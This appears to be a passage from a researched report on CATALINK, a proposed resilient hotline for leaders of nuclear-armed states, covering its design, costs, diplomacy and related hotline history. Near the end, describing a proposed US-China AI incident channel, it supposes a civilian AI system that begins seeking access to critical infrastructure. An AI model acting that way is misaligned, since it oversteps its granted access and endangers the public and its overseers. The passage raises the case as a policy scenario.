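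The designers insisted that ROCCS run all the time, because emergency equipment that sits idle tends to fail when it is needed. Constant operation would show engineers which links had broken. It would also help with a problem Grosse had raised, that preventing traffic analysis and denial-of-service attacks was harder than keeping messages secret. In traffic analysis, a spy who cannot read messages still learns from their timing and volume. A burst of activity on a quiet hotline would reveal that leaders were talking, but a steady stream of encrypted data would hide the burst. Constant traffic would not prevent jamming, so ROCCS would rely on several frequencies and routes to withstand it.

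*Last Chance* favours putting the relays at sea, on ships or rigs. The designers expected fewer regulatory obstacles there than for aircraft or ground stations, and thought a sea-based mesh would best survive an attack. Satellites would cost too much to launch and run, and undersea signals might not travel far enough. The regulatory argument applies mainly to the United States, since the aviation and communications agencies the designers named are both American. They offered no test of the claim about survival. Moscow and New Delhi are also hundreds of kilometres inland, so reaching them from a mesh at sea would require another link that could survive an attack.

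The network would have to be large. If each ship could reach the next from 50 kilometres away, a single chain across 5,000 kilometres of ocean would need about 100 relays, and losing one relay could break the chain. Adding alternative routes would require several times as many relays. In 2022, Reiner called ROCCS "an incredibly complex technical challenge" and was still looking for people to work on it.

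### Open code and the AES precedent

Governments would not have to trust IST's claims about the system, because the code is public and each state would build its own Pucks, with its own suppliers, from a blueprint IST intends to provide. For states that cannot make the parts, *Last Chance* suggests a neutral manufacturer open to audit. ROCCS, by contrast, is a global network, so its users would have to own and maintain it jointly.

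Grosse argued that the United States should want its adversaries to have systems that even American hackers cannot break into. Leaders who doubt their communications have a reason to delegate launch decisions to subordinates, which makes an accidental or rogue launch more likely. He also wanted a review process strong enough that Americans could safely run code written by adversaries.

Tampering can still go undetected in a device with an open design. Grosse once planned to use AI to detect added parts by comparing a photograph of his computer's main board with its published layout. He soon realised that an attacker would instead swap the removable chips or overwrite their contents. A state that builds its own device avoids the risk of tampering in a rival's factory, but it is still exposed to flaws in its counterpart's device. If a third country has compromised the Indian Puck, Pakistan's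 messages to India leak however carefully Pakistan built its own.

IST's model for winning trust is the open competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). An earlier American standard had aroused suspicion because the National Security Agency had helped to alter its components and shorten its key, and nobody published the design criteria for those components. Fifteen proposals for a replacement entered the first round, and an audience member broke one during its presentation. After three public conferences, the US standards agency chose the work of two young Belgians, which surprised cryptographers but did not make them suspicious.

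Berson was cautious about repeating this for a hotline. The competitors in the AES contest knew one another from a long-established series of conferences. A hotline would need soldiers and officials from hostile countries to form a similar community, while their governments might regard the hotline as a fair target for spying. He expected the work to take years. His list of the competitors' nationalities also includes only four of the nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Britain, France and Israel. The AES contest therefore shows that foreigners can come to trust an American-run process, but it is little evidence of whether Russia or China would help to design a hotline.

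Participants in the 2019 workshop wanted a small team to direct CATALINK's prototype closely and outsiders to attack it later, whereas the AES contest began with rival designs. The workshop's approach is quicker, but it gives other countries less say in the basic design choices.

### Tests and rehearsals

A leader who has never used the Puck is unlikely to start during a nuclear crisis. The 2020 plan therefore calls for a daily test signal and regular practice exchanges between staff and between senior decision-makers. The Puck would travel with the leader, as the officer with the nuclear codes travels with the American president. Users would also agree on how soon to expect a reply, because a long silence could cause alarm.

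Practicing with the system conflicts with the wish to keep it for emergencies, and *Last Chance* does not resolve the conflict. *hotline*, posted by the GitHub account n2vi with the project's public code, restricts CATALINK to heads of government and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat the system's purpose. Staff could rehearse the procedures under such a rule, but a leader would still have to take part to become comfortable with the device.

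### The 2020 budget and the state of the project in 2026

*Last Chance* gives separate estimates for the Puck and the network.

| Work | Time | Budget | Planned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 12 months | $10–12 million | Initial prototype |
| ROCCS, design | Months 0–6 | $1–2 million | Simulator and a limited prototype with fewer than 10 nodes |
| ROCCS, pilot | Months 6–12 | $7–10 million | Software-based radio and a network of 100 nodes |
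| ROCCS, field tests | Months 12–24 | $10 million | 1,000 nodes worldwide, then launch with nine to fourteen states |

The plan leaves unclear whether these budgets overlap. The first year of work on ROCCS costs $8–12 million, close to the figure for the Puck. The whole programme costs $18–22 million if the Puck's budget is part of the network's, or $28–34 million if the two are separate. Neither total includes running costs, which the team was to estimate during the final stage. The $10 million for that stage also looks low, since it comes to $10,000 for each of the 1,000 nodes. That might buy a radio relay on an existing ship, but not the ship itself.

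On the 2020 timetable, ROCCS would have launched about two years after work began. In December 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced in *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025) that the blueprint existed and the technology was viable. IST's project website still describes the team as developing that blueprint, and the FAQ lists prototypes of the Puck and ROCCS as in progress. IST's 2026 accounts do not report a 100-node pilot or a trial at sea.

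The public code is a proof of concept. It includes a program for handling messages on the Puck, a network program, and papers on the two protocols, one between Pucks and one between a Puck and ROCCS. n2vi reports that the code has exchanged "a few messages" but is still far from a product for real use. n2vi expects an international team to build the professional version.

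## Whether states would adopt it and leaders would answer

Even if CATALINK worked technically, it would help only if governments installed it and leaders answered. The record of existing hotlines gives reasons to doubt both. That record comes mostly from two-party lines that were working, so it is better evidence of how leaders behave than of how well IST's design would work.

### Calls that went unanswered

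In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The two governments had opened a presidential link three years earlier, but when Washington repeatedly tried to reach Chinese leaders, they did not respond. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said that "it is sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone". Because of episodes like this, *Call me, maybe?*, a 2023 Founders Pledge study on hotlines written for philanthropists, recommends finding out why China does not pick up in a crisis.

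In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who did not take the call. The Chinese defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to *A Crisis in Communication*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Better equipment would not have addressed this political objection.

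Other governments have left hotlines unused. The Soviet Union did not use its line to Washington in September 1983, when its warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. India and Pakistan reportedly did not use theirs in March 2022, after India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. China does sometimes answer. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) cites reports that the two militaries used their telephone link in 2020, when Chinese officers feared an American surprise attack. General Mark Milley allegedly promised his Chinese counterpart a call before any attack.

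A state can also ignore a call deliberately. Taylor and Bean point out that doing so communicates something, and they cite warnings from American diplomats that China avoids hotlines to keep its opponents uncertain. CATALINK would not remove that motive, and its read receipts might even make silence send a stronger signal, because the sender would know the message had been read.

For *China* (2024), Mishra interviewed Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a member of IST's working group on crisis communications. Zhao said China tends to use bilateral channels for private, substantive exchanges and multilateral meetings for publicity. In a crisis with several rivals, it might prefer several bilateral channels.

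This preference is less of a problem for CATALINK than it first appears, because a Chinese leader could use the Puck to write privately to one other leader. Only the agreement to set up the system and run ROCCS together is multilateral.

Chinese procedure, as Zhao describes it, poses a more practical difficulty. A telecommunications directorate in Beijing receives messages from presidential and defence hotlines and forwards them. If the same office kept the Puck, messages between the two leaders would still pass through officials.

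According to the Institute for Security and Technology, David Helvey, a former senior Pentagon official for the Indo-Pacific, opened its February 2026 workshop in Geneva by saying that hotlines depend on trust, aligned incentives and authority that governments delegate in advance. He said that without existing relationships and people authorised to speak, even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond. On military lines, an officer may need permission to answer. A head of government does not, which favours CATALINK's focus on leaders, but a leader can still hesitate.

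The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) accepts that much of the obstacle is political. Mishra told Zhao that some of the strongest resistance to multilateral crisis communications came from a lack of political will, and IST's 2026 brief also cites distrust. IST proposes a series of confidence-building measures to familiarize users with the system before a crisis. Governments could also keep using the lines they already prefer, because CATALINK would be an additional channel.

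Rehearsal could help a leader who hesitates, but it would do little when a government withholds contact on purpose. In the brief, these measures also come after states have expressed interest, so they cannot create the political will to begin.

### More than the transfer of information

Taylor and Bean's main criticism applies even when the other side answers. They argue that hotline planners treat communication as information passing between points in a network. On this view, communication fails when noise corrupts the signal or the receiver decodes it wrongly. As a result, Taylor and Bean argue, planners pay too little attention to how two people build trust, learn from each other and improvise during an exchange.

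In the 1967 exchange between Moscow and Washington, a single Soviet message could serve several purposes at once. Encryption and authentication would have protected the text, but Johnson would still have had to decide how to interpret it. Taylor and Bean also cite Rich and Craig's argument that American and Soviet officials escaped the Cuban missile crisis only because they found ways to communicate about their own communication.

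Taylor and Bean direct this criticism at hotline planning in general, but they name CATALINK's developers among those who should consider it. They call the choice of text reasonable and want researchers to test it in simulated exchanges. Written messages encourage deliberation and leave a record, but they may be too slow if new weapons leave leaders less time to decide. The estimate that a question and answer on CATALINK could take up to 20 minutes gives some support to that concern.

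IST's planned practice exchanges could answer part of the criticism if leaders or their close advisers used them to work through disagreements over meaning, whereas a daily test signal would show only that the equipment worked.

### Whether hotlines change outcomes

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times. It quotes Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, who called the line "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. The Institute for Security and Technology calls direct lines one of the "quiet successes" of nuclear risk reduction. Neither statement shows what would have happened without such lines.

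Founders Pledge, which advises technology entrepreneurs on their giving, studied the hotline messages from the Six-Day War of June 1967. Governments have declassified all of them, so its researchers did not have to rely on a selection that officials had chosen to release. They coded 85.7 percent of the messages as crisis management, 4.8 percent as threats or escalation, and 9.5 percent as mixed or unclear. These percentages are consistent with 18, one and two messages out of 21.

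The sample covers one war, and the coding classifies messages by purpose without measuring their effects. Scholars disagree even about single exchanges. Desmond Ball, an Australian defence scholar, thought the messages of 10 June 1967 might have prevented a confrontation between the superpowers, whereas Miller, writing in 2021, thought the hotline had intensified the crisis at a critical moment.

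Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War* reports that Johnson later praised Kosygin for starting the exchange and said it had eased the situation. The journal version, *The Soviet use of the Moscow–Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), nevertheless calls the hotline a poor channel for crisis negotiations and says it becomes less effective when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it. CATALINK would have the same problem, since a leader can receive a message in minutes and still wait hours for advice from an embassy.

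Historians also cannot observe how the same crisis would have gone without a hotline. Better relations may lead two states to set up a line and also to settle their disputes, without the line causing the settlement. The spread of hotlines does not prove that they are effective either, because governments may want them for prestige or simply believe that they work.

Founders Pledge rated new hotlines as a low priority. The pairs of states whose wars would do the most damage already have hotlines, and mobile phones and encrypted apps have made a dedicated line less necessary in peacetime. More hotlines of the current kind would also spread equipment that may fail in a war.

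This judgement does not apply directly to CATALINK. Founders Pledge discussed IST's project separately, as part of work to make hotlines survivable, and considered that work neglected. The United States was spending about $4 billion a year on its nuclear command and communications systems, but Founders Pledge found no public sign that any government was strengthening the links between states.

They still advised donors to study effectiveness first. One proposed wargame would randomly assign some teams a working hotline and others a broken one, providing the comparison missing from IST's Geneva exercise. A game with 100 to 200 players would cost about $25,000 to $50,000. Ten games would therefore cost at most $500,000, or 5 percent of $10 million, roughly the low estimate for the first Puck prototype. A donor could test the central assumption without delaying the engineering much.

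### A small chance of stopping a very large war

The best argument for CATALINK in the Founders Pledge study is that it could help leaders keep a war from escalating after it has begun. A full nuclear exchange could kill perhaps a thousand times as many people as a limited one, so even a slight chance of preventing that escalation would be valuable. Ordinary networks may have failed by then, leaving few other ways to propose a ceasefire. In one of the study's examples, a nuclear war between India and Pakistan disables satellites, and the United States, Russia and China lose contact just when they want to assure one another that they are staying out.

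Founders Pledge illustrated the argument with round numbers. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year. Four in five such wars stay limited and kill 1 million people, while the fifth escalates and kills 1 billion. Existing hotlines are useless once the war starts. A resilient hotline prevents one in every thousand escalations, which lowers the chance of escalation from 20 percent to 19.98 percent. The expected benefit is then

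0.01 × 0.0002 × (1,000,000,000 − 1,000,000) ≈ 2,000 lives a year.

The first row below gives that result. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Change in assumption | Expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| Chance of nuclear war is 0.1 percent a year | 200 |
| Hotline prevents one escalation in 10,000 | 200 |
| Escalated war kills 5 billion people | 10,000 |
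| Hotline has a one-in-ten chance of ever entering service | 200 |
| Hotline raises the chance of escalation to 20.02 percent | −2,000 |

The result depends most on the hotline's effect, which nobody has measured. A message can stop an escalation only if the equipment survives, the recipient is alive and willing to answer, and both leaders can restrain their forces. The last row is also a real possibility. Founders Pledge was unsure whether hotlines reduce escalation at all, and noted that leaders who fear losing contact might be more cautious about starting a war. The assumption that existing lines would fail is also uncertain, because their technical details are secret.

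Founders Pledge assessed CATALINK itself only in outline and did not recommend for or against funding it. It judged the proposal's prospects by two rough precedents. Washington and Moscow had updated their hotline three times in 59 years, and about 10 percent of the grants in an American programme for high-risk research had produced a spectacular success. The hotline record is probably too encouraging for CATALINK, since those updates needed only two governments that already shared a line. Founders Pledge added that the technology could help emergency teams even if no state adopted it.

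### Backers without nuclear weapons

CATALINK's named government backers are Switzerland and Germany, neither of which has nuclear weapons. The German Federal Foreign Office made a grant in July 2022, according to the *CATALINK* page of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In January 2025, IST announced that the German and Swiss foreign ministries would support the project politically and financially through 2027. Private money had been scarcer. Founders Pledge found a $50,000 grant from the MacArthur Foundation to IST's predecessor in 2019 for work on weaknesses in nuclear communications, but MacArthur has since stopped funding nuclear work.

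The European Leadership Network also publicly associated itself with the proposal by republishing part of Shah and Walker's 2021 article. In that passage, they argued that nuclear-armed states could evaluate CATALINK without changing their policies, postures or arsenals. They wrote on behalf of both their organisations, so the passage is a joint appeal, not an independent assessment.

The 2026 brief reports work with governments and civil society in nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states, but it names no nuclear-armed government as a supporter. It also describes steps to take "once states express interest". According to IST, CATALINK needs the support of most nuclear-armed states and ideally all of them.

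A government may hesitate even if it likes the idea. According to Founders Pledge, states may avoid joint work on resilient hotlines because it could expose weaknesses in their own nuclear communications and make their deterrent less credible. IST's plan for each state to build its own Pucks from public designs reduces that risk, though the states would still have to agree on how to connect them to ROCCS.

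IST has proposed starting with the P5, the five nuclear-armed states recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT): the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Zhao told Mishra that China considers crisis management a useful topic, unlike most nuclear issues, but has not been quick to accept specific measures. He advised IST to seek agreement on general principles before technical details, and thought experts in all the nuclear-armed states could discuss its ideas more widely.

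A smaller group might move faster. South Korea, Japan and the United States activated a three-way hotline in October 2023, three months after announcing it. A hotline can therefore have more than two parties, but these three are allies, and only one has nuclear weapons.

### The 2026 treaty conference

IST has sought support mainly at NPT meetings. Germany and Switzerland sponsored a discussion of nuclear crises that IST and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held at the United Nations in May 2025. IST then planned to promote CATALINK at the treaty's review conference in New York in April and May 2026.

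That conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the last draft had fuller language on crisis communications and contacts between militaries than the first. But the negotiators had dropped a reference to interference with communications and command systems. The conference president never put the draft forward for adoption.

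*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the conference's failure largely to a dispute over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme, rather than to crisis communications. The American delegate said the United States had been ready to accept the final draft. This suggests that at least one nuclear power could accept general wording on crisis communications, though that is a much smaller step than installing a Puck.

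The P5 also worked together to remove more specific commitments from the text, although these concerned the size and role of their arsenals. China said it had no interest in the multilateral talks on arms control and strategic stability that the United States was proposing. Britain, France and the United States urged all five states to join such talks and adopt concrete measures to reduce risk. China's position makes an early agreement among the five less likely, although China was not rejecting CATALINK itself.

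The next review conference is in 2031. Even a successful one would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are outside the treaty, so IST needs another way to reach almost half of CATALINK's intended users.

### A separate line for AI incidents

Researchers concerned with risks from AI have shown some interest in CATALINK. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 interview with Reiner gave the project publicity but was not an evaluation. In 2024, Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for global catastrophic risks at Founders Pledge, drew on the history of hotlines for a different purpose.

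Ruhl proposed that the United States and China set up a hotline for AI incidents or agree to discuss them on their existing lines. One side might explain that its malfunctioning military drone was not attacking on orders, or the two might discuss a civilian AI system in a third country that had begun seeking access to critical infrastructure. Ruhl modeled the proposal on a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow would notify each other of nuclear accidents. Ruhl warned that China had ignored crisis lines before, and hoped that regular use of the new one would help change that habit.

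In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to create such a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the White House and China's State Council that match except in their term for AI. The agreement fits Zhao's account that China prefers bilateral channels. It is not an endorsement of CATALINK, which has different users and a different purpose.

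An agreement was also only the first step. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, recommends regular meetings, a shared definition of an incident, notification procedures and a joint review afterwards. *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of IST, takes a similar position, and its full title calls for "a habit of talking". In mid-November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
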